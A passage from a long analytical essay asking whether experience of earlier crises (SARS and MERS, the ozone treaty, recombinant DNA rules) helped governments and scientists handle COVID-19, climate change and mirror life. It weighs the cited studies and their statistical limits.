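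Testing was another weakness. South Korea's national disease agency ran every test itself until late May 2015, then brought in 17 regional institutes, five commercial laboratories and 40 hospitals in about a week. In early June the number of tests was still rising while the number of patients fell, because there had been too little capacity to test everyone who needed it (*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* gives the sequence).

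The reforms that followed addressed these failures. In 2016 the health ministry concluded that contact tracing, isolation and quarantine, rather than new medicines, had ended the outbreak. The National Assembly added an article on disclosing information to the public during an epidemic. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* treats this article as part of the basis for the country's later policy of testing and tracing. The government also opened an emergency operations centre that monitors infectious diseases around the clock and regularly simulates outbreaks. According to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*, new emergency rules let regulators approve a test in one to two weeks instead of several months.

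Officals used the approval rules early in 2020. They worked with biotechnology companies soon after scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence, and laboratories had an approved kit by 4 February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, or 7 February, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*. South Korea had expanded testing during an outbreak in 2015, but this time it did so well before the surge, when daily new cases rose from 2 on 18 February to 909 on 29 February. By the end of February, laboratories could run more than 15,000 tests a day.

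South Korea's preparations had gaps. The country had built more isolation rooms with negative air pressure, which stops contaminated air from escaping, but these filled quickly when cases peaked. Officials turned training centres owned by companies such as Samsung and LG into treatment centres, and 15 of these admitted over 3,000 patients in three weeks, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Many South Korean experts thought the reforms had been too weak. The country had not built the specialised hospitals they wanted, and its disease agency was still part of the health ministry.

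### Singapore after SARS

Singapore had 238 SARS cases and 33 deaths in 2003, and 41 per cent of the cases were healthcare workers. Kim, Goh and Kang (2022), in *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration*, describe how the health ministry first ran the response alone, then found that it needed resources from other ministries. In the middle of the outbreak, the government created a three-tier command structure under the home affairs minister. By 2004 it had a permanent crisis group of senior officials from all ministries. In 2020 it added a taskforce under the ministers for health and national development, which included more than twice as many ministries as the 2003 response.

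Singapore also changed its Infectious Diseases Act to support surveillance, contact tracing and quarantine, and later built a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, according to *Exiting the pandemic* and *SARS-CoV-2 epidemiology and control, different scenarios for Turkey*. *Singapore's Pandemic Preparedness* sets out the main parts of the country's new pandemic plan, which covered any acute respiratory infection, not only SARS. By 2 January 2020 the health ministry had told doctors which patients to treat as suspected cases. Public hospitals could soon run 2,200 tests a day, and 969 local clinics assessed people with respiratory symptoms to keep them from overwhelming the hospitals.

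The contribution of Singapore's stockpiles is less clear. Kim and colleagues credit the government with contingency plans for essential medical supplies, but local companies also had to start making masks during the pandemic.

Some lessons from SARS were too closely tied to that disease. People with SARS mainly infected others once they were visibly ill, so checking for fever was a sensible way to find them, and Singaporean engineers developed a thermal scanner to do this in 2003. Singapore required daily temperature checks in workplaces and schools again in 2020, but people often spread COVID-19 before they had any symptoms. SARS had spread through hospitals, but the worst early outbreak of COVID-19 was in an unfamiliar setting, crowded dormitories for foreign workers, with more than 50,000 cases in five months. Outside the dormitories, Singapore never recorded more than 51 cases in a day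 in 2020. The death rate was very low in both groups, so the response still succeeded by the most important measure, but the plans protected some residents much better than others.

### The SARS imprint

South Korea and Singapore are well-known successes, but anyone who looks only at successes will find preparations that seem useful. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) made a broader comparison in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*. They proposed that SARS had left an "imprint", a memory that made people and governments react sooner to a similar danger.

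Ru and colleagues first compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories outside mainland China between 20 and 31 January 2020. Only 25 of these had confirmed a COVID-19 case by the end of the month. Google scores search interest from 0 to 100, and the average score for "coronavirus" was 9.2. After adjustment for economic output, population, current cases, trade with China and continent, the score was 13.5 points higher in places that had had SARS cases and 19.3 points higher in those with SARS deaths. The gap remained when they left out Asia, but only ten places in the sample had had SARS deaths, and few of those were outside Asia.

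Searching for information is a sign of attention, not capacity. The more important test was how 142 governments reacted to their own cases up to 10 May 2020. Ru and colleagues modelled the chance that a government which had not yet adopted a strict measure would do so on a given day:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*C* + *b*₂*CS* + *b*₃*S* + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline chance on day *t*, *C* is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of cases, and *S* is 1 if SARS had killed anyone in the country and 0 if not. When cases rise about 2.7-fold, the chance is multiplied by *e* to the power *b*₁ in countries without SARS deaths, and by *e* to the power (*b*₁ + *b*₂) in countries with them. The published coefficients give these multipliers:

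| Measure | Countries without SARS deaths | Countries with SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Closing workplaces | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Cancelling public events | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Restricting gatherings | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Restricting movement within the country | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Restricting international travel | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Governments in places where people had died of SARS reacted more strongly as COVID-19 cases rose. Ru and colleagues put the difference for schools at 114.51 per cent, but they calculated this by dividing one multiplier by another, which does not measure the gap. The results do not show how many days these governments gained, because the paper does not report *b*₃, the difference that did not depend on the number of cases.

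The evidence on health outcomes is much weaker. Between 11 March and 11 May 2020, countries that had recorded SARS deaths had fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per person and a lower death rate among those cases. Ru and colleagues report differences of 59.2 and 24.6 per cent, but are inconsistent about whether these show how much higher the figures were in countries without SARS deaths or how much lower they were in countries with them. They did not adjust the averages for any other differences between the countries.

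Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, came closest to replicating the work, though they studied infections and deaths instead of government reactions. They compared up to 99 countries in each week of 2020 and adjusted for about twenty other characteristics, including age, temperature and hospital beds. Their coefficients imply that a country one standard deviation above another in SARS experience had about 30 per cent fewer confirmed cases and 30 to 40 per cent fewer deaths. The link held when they also adjusted for trust in government.

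This is useful support, but China may have heavily influenced the result. It had by far the most SARS cases, and after the first months it reported very few COVID-19 cases for its population. Chang and colleagues included mainland China, whereas Ru and colleagues left it out. In the first seven weeks, when China had most of the world's COVID-19 cases, SARS experience was associated with more infections.

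Neither analysis fully separates experience from geography and good government. Singapore is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who arrived. Chang and colleagues adjusted for trust and the strength of the legal system but not for being an island, and Ru and colleagues adjusted for none of these. *Factors Influencing Asia-Pacific Countries' Success Level in Curbing COVID-19* (Ling, Suhud and colleagues, 2021) ranked seven Asia-Pacific countries using data up to June 2020, placing Vietnam first, New Zealand second, and South Korea and Singapore in the middle. Vietnam had been through SARS, but New Zealand had almost no experience of it. The ranking used total cases rather than cases per person, which favours small countries, but New Zealand's success still shows that a country could do very well without practice.

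### Experienced countries that did badly

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, compared 80 countries and found no consistent benefit from experience with earlier epidemics. They measured years of life lost to COVID-19 by early January 2021, which gives more weight to deaths of younger people, and looked for combinations of conditions associated with high or low losses. Britain, Spain, Sweden, Greece, Chile and Argentina had all experienced an earlier epidemic and were fairly rich, but they responded late and lost many years of life. Japan and Croatia had no such experience, but they responded quickly and lost few.

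This is a serious objection to the idea that any past epidemic helps, but a weaker one to near transfer. Chen and colleagues counted a country as experienced if it had been affected by SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, however mildly. Britain had only a few SARS cases, and in Latin America the earlier epidemic was often Zika, which spreads mainly through mosquitoes. Learning to control mosquitoes does not give a health ministry practice in tracing the contacts of people with a respiratory infection.

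The United States had also encountered SARS and MERS, without a large outbreak of either, and it lost more than 1,000 years of life per 100,000 people to COVID-19. This fits Ru and colleagues' finding that SARS deaths were associated with stronger reactions than SARS cases were. Flood managers also gave more weight to disasters they had lived through. Countries that had watched SARS from a distance may even have learned the wrong lesson, attributing its limited spread to the virus rather than to other people's efforts to contain it. Many Western governments initially assumed that the new virus would stay mostly in East and Southeast Asia, as SARS had, according to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*.

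Canada fits the transfer claim less well. It had two large waves of SARS and more than 40 deaths, yet reacted slowly in 2020. David Naylor, who led the country's review of SARS, estimated that governments had carried out about 80 per cent of its recommendations, including better cooperation between federal and provincial authorities. According to *COVID-19 in Canada*, Naylor thought they had not gone far enough, and hospitals still had to treat an overwhelming number of patients. But Ru and colleagues cite Naylor's view that SARS had greatly helped Canada's response. Both accounts could be true if the experience of SARS improved Canada's response but did not prepare it well enough.

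China had more experience of SARS than any other country. In 2003 it told the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS about three months after the first case, but it reported COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, within weeks of the first known patients. In early February 2020, McCloskey and Heymann judged in *SARS to novel coronavirus* that China had responded better because it had applied many lessons from SARS, though not every lesson had worked. But China did not publicly confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January. It locked down Wuhan three days later, when travellers had already carried the virus abroad. The improved response was not enough to contain the new virus, which spread more easily than the SARS virus.

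### Swine flu and empty stockpiles

The 2009 swine flu pandemic was a different kind of rehearsal because it reached most of the world and was milder than governments had feared. Critics accused some governments of overreacting. France, for example, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only a small fraction. Its national stock of protective masks then shrank from more than a billion to just over a hundred million by early 2020. The United States used tens of millions of N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, from its federal stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

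A small emergency can therefore use up capacity as well as build it. Hospitals use the masks, and once the danger passes, the money to replace them has to compete with other government spending, even if nobody has become complacent. A mild pandemic might also make politicians less willing to pay to prepare for the next one, but a smaller stockpile is not enough to show that it did, because budgets were tight after the 2008 financial crisis and France had also shifted responsibility for some masks to employers.

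Swine flu may also have led Singapore to create the colour-coded alert system it used during COVID-19. On 7 February 2020, Singapore raised the alert to orange, the second-highest level, and cancelled or postponed large events. *Impact of COVID-19 national response on primary care utilisation in Singapore* dates the system to the swine flu pandemic, though other accounts treat it as part of the plan that followed SARS.

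### The dispute over preparedness scores

If practice builds capacity, countries with more capacity should have had fewer deaths. The Global Health Security Index seemed to offer a way to check this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published it in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the United States had the highest score.

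*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between countries' preparedness scores and their deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation reversed over time in the larger European Union countries and Britain, from 0.52 early on to none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The virus had reached rich, well-connected countries first, and these countries were also better at counting deaths.

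Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for under-reporting and age in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what would normally have been expected, and divided them by the deaths each country would have had at American death rates:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ (*u*₁*p*₁ + *u*₂*p*₂ + *u*₃*p*₃ + …)

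where *p* is the number of people in an age group and *u* is the COVID-19 death rate for that group in the United States. Suppose American rates imply 10,000 deaths in a country with a young population. If it had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.5, even if its deaths per million look low beside those of an older country.

The correlation between scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. Among countries with similar income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but the link disappeared when they used figures from WHO or *The Economist* instead. Those figures rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which may make them less accurate for countries with poor records, but there is no complete count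 to check against. Two members of the team had also written the 2021 edition of the Index.

Higher Index scores were associated with fewer age-adjusted excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 across 145 non-island countries and territories (correlation −0.53), but there was no clear link across 49 islands. An island with few laboratories could still keep the virus out by closing its border, which counted for little in the Index.

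Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries, higher Index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was mostly no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the Index and emerging ones 47.4, so the score may largely have reflected how developed a country was. Jang and colleagues conclude that differences in wealth and institutions explain the pattern better than preparedness does. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample included few poor countries.

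### General and specific capacity

The parts of the Index that best predicted deaths were mostly not about disease. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between the mortality ratio and government effectiveness, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.12 for practising those plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The "risk environment" category, which covers government effectiveness, public confidence, inequality and infrastructure, was the only one still linked to fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. Jang and colleagues found that risk environment and early detection were the only two categories that were significant in 2021.

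Specific preparations can still be useful. The Index relies on public information, so it can more easily record whether a country has a plan than whether staff know how to use it. South Korea's test-approval rules were a small part of its health system, but they addressed a weakness that had already caused trouble. A score that averages dozens of capacities could easily fail to reflect the value of a specific preparation like this.

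General capacity also seems to affect whether specific preparations work. The United States had laboratories, scientists and the highest score, but its age-adjusted death rate was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state policies, mixed public messages and early rules that slowed testing. The governments of South Korea and Singapore could carry out reforms after their outbreaks and then coordinate the use of those reforms. If these governments were already effective before SARS and MERS, that may explain part of their success.

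The dispute over scores cannot settle the transfer claim, because it concerns whether capacity helps rather than where countries got it. Nobody has shown that handling SARS or MERS made a government more effective in general, although there is some evidence that public behaviour changed. A 2020 poll found that South Koreans followed health advice more closely than they had during MERS, and Ru and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing. Fear of a more dangerous epidemic could explain the South Korean result, but it less easily explains the difference between countries.

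The best evidence is for specific capacity that was broad enough to use against a new virus. Rules for approving tests quickly help against any infection that laboratories can detect, while fever scanners help only if infectious people have a fever. Even the broader measures have not been tested against a virus as deadly as SARS and as contagious as COVID-19, which would be unprecedented for Singapore and South Korea too. In Singapore, SARS killed 14 per cent of confirmed patients, whereas COVID-19 had killed 0.09 per cent by August 2022, after vaccines and better treatments had become available. Testing and tracing would still help against a virus that combined the two, but they depend on workers, many of whom might be ill or afraid to come in.

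## From the ozone treaty to the climate treaties

Singapore could keep deaths from COVID-19 low even while other governments failed, but no country can protect the atmosphere alone. Protecting it is a global public good, so governments need practice at sharing the cost. They got some through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which they used to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Ten years later, many of the same governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit the gases that warm the climate, but it was much less successful.

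Ozone loss was a high-stakes risk. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that forecasters in the 1980s expected that, without controls, half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected more than five million extra American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. But ozone loss was cheaper and simpler to stop than climate change. The two treaties are therefore evidence on whether solving an easier problem prepares states for a harder one, not on whether practice on small dangers prepares them for large ones.

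### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal for refrigerators because they do not catch fire or poison people, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Some CFCs last a century or more, so governments that waited for serious damage could not quickly reverse it. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957.

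The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. At Montreal they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998, with a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first. Every country has now joined, and members have almost eliminated nearly 100 chemicals.

The ozone treaty made it fairly easy to tighten limits on chemicals. Expert panels report at least every four years on the ozone layer and on which substitutes are ready. Engineers from the industries concerned help write the technical reports, so governments learn which uses they could already give up. Members can then "adjust" the treaty to speed up cuts in a chemical it already covers, and an adjustment binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries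 that ratify it.

The limits apply to each country's production of a chemical and also to its consumption, which the treaty defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

If the treaty limited only production, a country could close its factories and import the same chemicals from a country outside the treaty. Economists call this leakage. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that limiting consumption reduces leakage and so makes countries more willing to join.

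Developing countries had to reach the same end point as rich ones, but ten years later. Rich countries pay for this through a Multilateral Fund, and had contributed 2.27 billion dollars to it by July 2007. Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Each new member therefore shrank the market left to outsiders, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough.

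The United States had already practised on an easier part of the problem. In 1978 it banned CFCs in most spray cans, and production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost. American companies began looking for substitutes, so they had less to lose from a treaty. When the US government began to support international controls in 1983, it was asking other countries to adopt a rule it had already tried. This fits the weak reading of the transfer claim, but progress was not automatic. In 1982, American delegates said they would not have banned the aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

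### What Kyoto copied and what it left out

The Montreal Protocol was a model for the climate treaties, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*. In both cases, governments first agreed on a general convention, then added a protocol with numerical limits. Both protocols set deadlines, asked less of developing countries, and drew on regular scientific assessments. In other ways they were very different.

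| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that must make cuts | All, with later deadlines for developing countries | Industrialised countries only |
| What the limits cover | Production and consumption of particular chemicals | Total emissions of six gases or groups of gases |
| How long they last | Permanently | Five years (2008–2012) |
| Help for developing countries | A fund pays the cost of complying | Projects that cut emissions earn credits to sell |
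| Trade limits with non-members | Yes | No |

Governments had decided on the first of these differences before they began to draft the treaty. In 1995 they adopted the Berlin Mandate, which said the negotiations should "not introduce any new commitments" for developing countries (Depledge, 2000, *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*). Industrialised countries then agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level.

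### Why Kyoto achieved less

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to persuade countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that strengthening one can weaken another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan refused to join without generous credit for the carbon their forests and land absorbed. The treaty kept two important members but required smaller cuts from them.

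Many countries also seemed likely to miss their targets. In 2005, Canada's emissions exceeded its limit by 31 per cent of their 1990 level, and Spain's by 38 per cent, although Spain would still comply if the European Union met its joint target. Russia and Ukraine were far below their limits because their economies had collapsed after 1990. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its government had to agree to the next limit, and could ask for one 130 tonnes higher and lose nothing. Canada withdrew in 2011 and faced no penalty. The other countries that had ratified formally met their targets, some by buying credits.

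Adding Montreal's trade ban to Kyoto would not easily have solved this. Customs officers can tell whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a steel beam how much coal was burned to make it, and making two identical beams in the same country can produce very different emissions. Barrett also warns that a ban severe enough to work might not be credible, or might start a trade war. Trade bans, which did much to sustain the ozone treaty, are therefore hard to apply to most of the world economy.

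Sunstein argues that the treaties differed mainly in what they offered the United States. The figures below are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto. The Montreal estimates come from the EPA, and Sunstein derived the Kyoto estimates from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
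|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if it acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent on Kyoto less than four cents. The United States would have gained by protecting the ozone layer even if no other country had. Climate change is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving others to cut emissions, although all would gain if everyone cut them.

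American politicians acted in line with these figures. In 1987, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone. Ten years later, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries. European governments, which had been cautious about CFCs, now pushed for deeper cuts than the Americans wanted. This reversal counts against far transfer, because the country with the most experience of leading a treaty on the atmosphere became one of the main obstacles to the next one.

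The figures are less certain than they look in the table. Sunstein's figures for the Montreal Protocol's worldwide benefits add up to about 1,130 billion dollars, less than a third of the benefit to the United States alone. The two totals would conflict if they measured the same thing, but they come from different studies, and the American one counts deaths up to 2165 whereas the global one stops at 2060. Estimates of Kyoto's yearly cost to an average American household ranged from about 70 dollars, in an early government analysis, to 2,700 dollars, in one funded by industry. Sunstein does not endorse any of these numbers and argues only that officials saw the Montreal Protocol as a bargain and Kyoto as a bad deal.

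Kyoto's low benefits also resulted partly from its design. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it set small cuts and left out China and India. A stronger treaty would have cost more and achieved more. Sunstein's explanation therefore overlaps with Barrett's, since a treaty that binds few large emitters brings those emitters little benefit.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, thinks that Sunstein's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest were well placed to sell the substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, heating and much of industry, and many of the companies responsible have nothing to sell in place of fossil fuels.

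### Did the ozone success mislead climate negotiators?

In *The New Politics of Climate Change*, the political scientist Victor puts more of the blame on the diplomats' methods. They relied on agreements open to every country, legally binding promises, and emission targets with deadlines. They took these methods from earlier environmental problems, and Victor thinks they were the wrong choice for the climate. If this is right, past success left negotiators with habits that did not suit climate change.

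The argument starts from the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or longer, so the world would have to cut emissions by about half just to stop it building up. Cuts that large require rebuilding the energy system, and no government knows how fast it can do that. A government can order a few factories to stop making CFCs by a certain date, but it cannot directly choose its economy's total emissions ten years from now. If its promise is legally binding, it will promise only what it is sure it can achieve. *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor 2016) supports this by citing research on European acid rain agreements, which found that binding commitments made governments wary, while non-binding ones let them aim higher.

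Talks among all countries add another difficulty, because the least willing countries can weaken the agreement. Victor writes in *Global Warming Gridlock* that twelve emitters, counting the European Union as one, account for 77 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. He proposes beginning with a small club of such countries, each offering to do more if the others did.

Some evidence suggests that diplomats followed the ozone example. In June 1988, nine months after the Montreal meeting, a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Emissions instead rose by 32 per cent by 2004. The target was the first of its kind and, like the new limits on CFCs, it set a percentage and a date. The timing suggests a link, but the conference might have chosen that form without the ozone example.

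Many of Kyoto's weaknesses, however, came from departing from the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators copied its targets and deadlines but left out the permanent limits, the duties for every country and the threat of trade restrictions. The negotiators also did not simply impose targets from above. In *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol*, Depledge (2022) objects that scholars often call the treaty "top-down" without defining the term, and so have spread a misunderstanding of the treaty. The targets support this objection. Russia, for example, accepted a limit equal to its 1990 emissions when its emissions were already 30 per cent below that level.

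The Montreal Protocol also began much as Victor recommends, with a few dozen members and a modest goal that they tightened as they learned. *Fixing the Climate*, Victor's later book with Sabel (2022), acknowledges something like this. It presents the ozone treaty as a success of experiment and learning, contrasts it with global climate diplomacy, and argues that the diplomats drew the wrong lesson from it. *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, Battistoni's reply to Sabel and Victor, questions their reliance on this example because three decades of admiration for the ozone treaty have done little for the climate.

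The Paris Agreement of 2015 offers a rough test of whether the model was to blame. It lets countries choose their own pledges, which they renew every five years. Victor compared this hopefully to trade diplomacy, which began in the 1940s with easy agreements and built up the confidence to attempt harder ones. His comparison applies the transfer claim to negotiation. But the new model has not yet brought emissions down. In 2024, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75 per cent higher than in 1990, and in January 2026 the United States left the agreement. The change may still have helped, since emissions might have risen faster without Paris. But this record suggests that climate change would have been very hard to stop even if nobody had followed the ozone example.

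### New gases under the old treaty

CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone. Barrett reports a 2007 study which found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. Most of this cut was a lucky side effect of protecting the ozone layer, so it provides little evidence about whether managing ozone depletion built capacity to manage climate change.

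Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. The Kyoto Protocol counted HFCs and carbon dioxide toward the same emissions total. Some refrigerant factories produced one type of HFC as waste, and could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying it as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so that they would have more waste to destroy. By one estimate, paying directly to eliminate this waste would have cost less than 100 million euros and saved 4.6 billion euros in credits.

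In 2008, Barrett suggested that a separate treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol could control these industrial gases better. A year later, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the protocol itself. Officials working on the climate convention objected that the gases belonged under their treaty, and one environmental group feared that the campaign would distract from the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Members of the ozone treaty nevertheless agreed to the change in October 2016 at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

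The Kigali Amendment uses the institutions that governments built for CFCs. The same expert panels advise on substitutes, and the same fund helps developing countries. Officials who had licensed imports of CFCs could do the same for HFCs. Most industrialised countries began cutting their use of HFCs in 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to stop increasing their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045, while India and a few others have slightly longer. A ban on trading HFCs with non-members begins in 2033.

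Kigali is the best evidence for transfer in the history of these treaties. Barrett made the prediction before Kigali, and because Kyoto and Kigali covered the same gases, chemistry cannot explain why governments accepted stricter rules in Kigali. Better substitutes were available by 2016, which probably helped. But this is near transfer, from one set of refrigerants to the next, often within the same companies, and it did not give anyone practice at closing coal-fired power stations.

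Scientists estimate that the amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. For the earlier controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, they estimate about 2.5°C. The gases themselves would have caused 1.7°C of that, and the rest is avoided by protecting plants that absorb carbon. Both estimates assume that without the treaty, people would keep using more and more of these chemicals. The second is especially uncertain, because some countries would probably have cut their use of CFCs anyway.

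By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified Kigali, including the United States, where more than twenty Republican senators voted for it in 2022. Countries comply almost fully with the older controls, and the ozone layer should recover by about 2066. It is too early to judge compliance with Kigali. The first limits for developing countries are loose, because negotiators added an allowance for the older refrigerants that HFCs would replace. Emissions of fluorinated gases, most of them HFCs, roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2024.

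### The return of CFC-11

Compliance figures depend on what governments report, and for one chemical those reports were wrong. Members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that the amount in the atmosphere was falling too slowly. They could work out emissions from a simple balance:

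yearly change in the amount = emissions − (amount ÷ average lifetime)

If the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas that lasts 50 years on average, about 100,000 tonnes will break down each year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced about 65,000. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks should have been shrinking. The scientists calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter.

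In 2019, researchers used measurements from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Investigators had already found foam makers there using the banned chemical because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by the end of 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

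Scientists had been taking these measurements for decades, mainly to track the chemicals' decline, and the records revealed a violation that official reports had missed. Many of the stations also measure HFCs, so they can help check compliance with Kigali. Scientists could not trace all of the extra CFC-11, however, because large parts of the world have no station nearby. The method is much harder to use for carbon dioxide. CFC-11 has no natural source, so an unexplained rise can only come from people, whereas plants and oceans release and absorb far more carbon dioxide each year than all the world's power stations emit.

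## From recombinant DNA rules to mirror life

Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 because they had spent decades measuring a known danger. Biologists have twice had to decide about dangers that nobody could measure, because the feared organism did not yet exist. In 1974 the concern was recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, and in 2024 it was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things. The fifty years in between can show whether managing the first risk prepared biologists for the second.

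The people who managed the risks of recombinant DNA did not think the stakes were low. Some feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections. As with Y2K, it became clear only later that the danger was small.

### A pause and then a rulebook

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers obeyed it. It also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the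 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*.

About 140 scientists attended the Asilomar conference, along with journalists and a few lawyers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that most participants agreed work could restart if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory then available.

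The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks, and three levels of biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Each institution had to set up a committee to check its researchers' plans, and a national committee advised NIH on the rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* credits the Asilomar statement with influencing these guidelines and the "biosafety levels" that laboratories around the world still use.

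Some of the practice happened outside science. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's, and the city made those rules law. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the ordinances gave companies stability and led the biotechnology firm Biogen to choose Cambridge for its pilot plant.

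### Was it right to relax the rules?

NIH loosened the guidelines in several steps between 1978 and 1982, until most experiments were exempt or needed only local oversight. Nobody had traced an illness to recombinant DNA, but that alone was weak evidence of safety, as the earlier steep approaches to Burbank airport had been. If each experiment had a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing harm, laboratories would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 experiments without any. That risk would be intolerable if the harm were an epidemic. A clean record also can't show whether the work was safe in itself or the precautions were preventing accidents.

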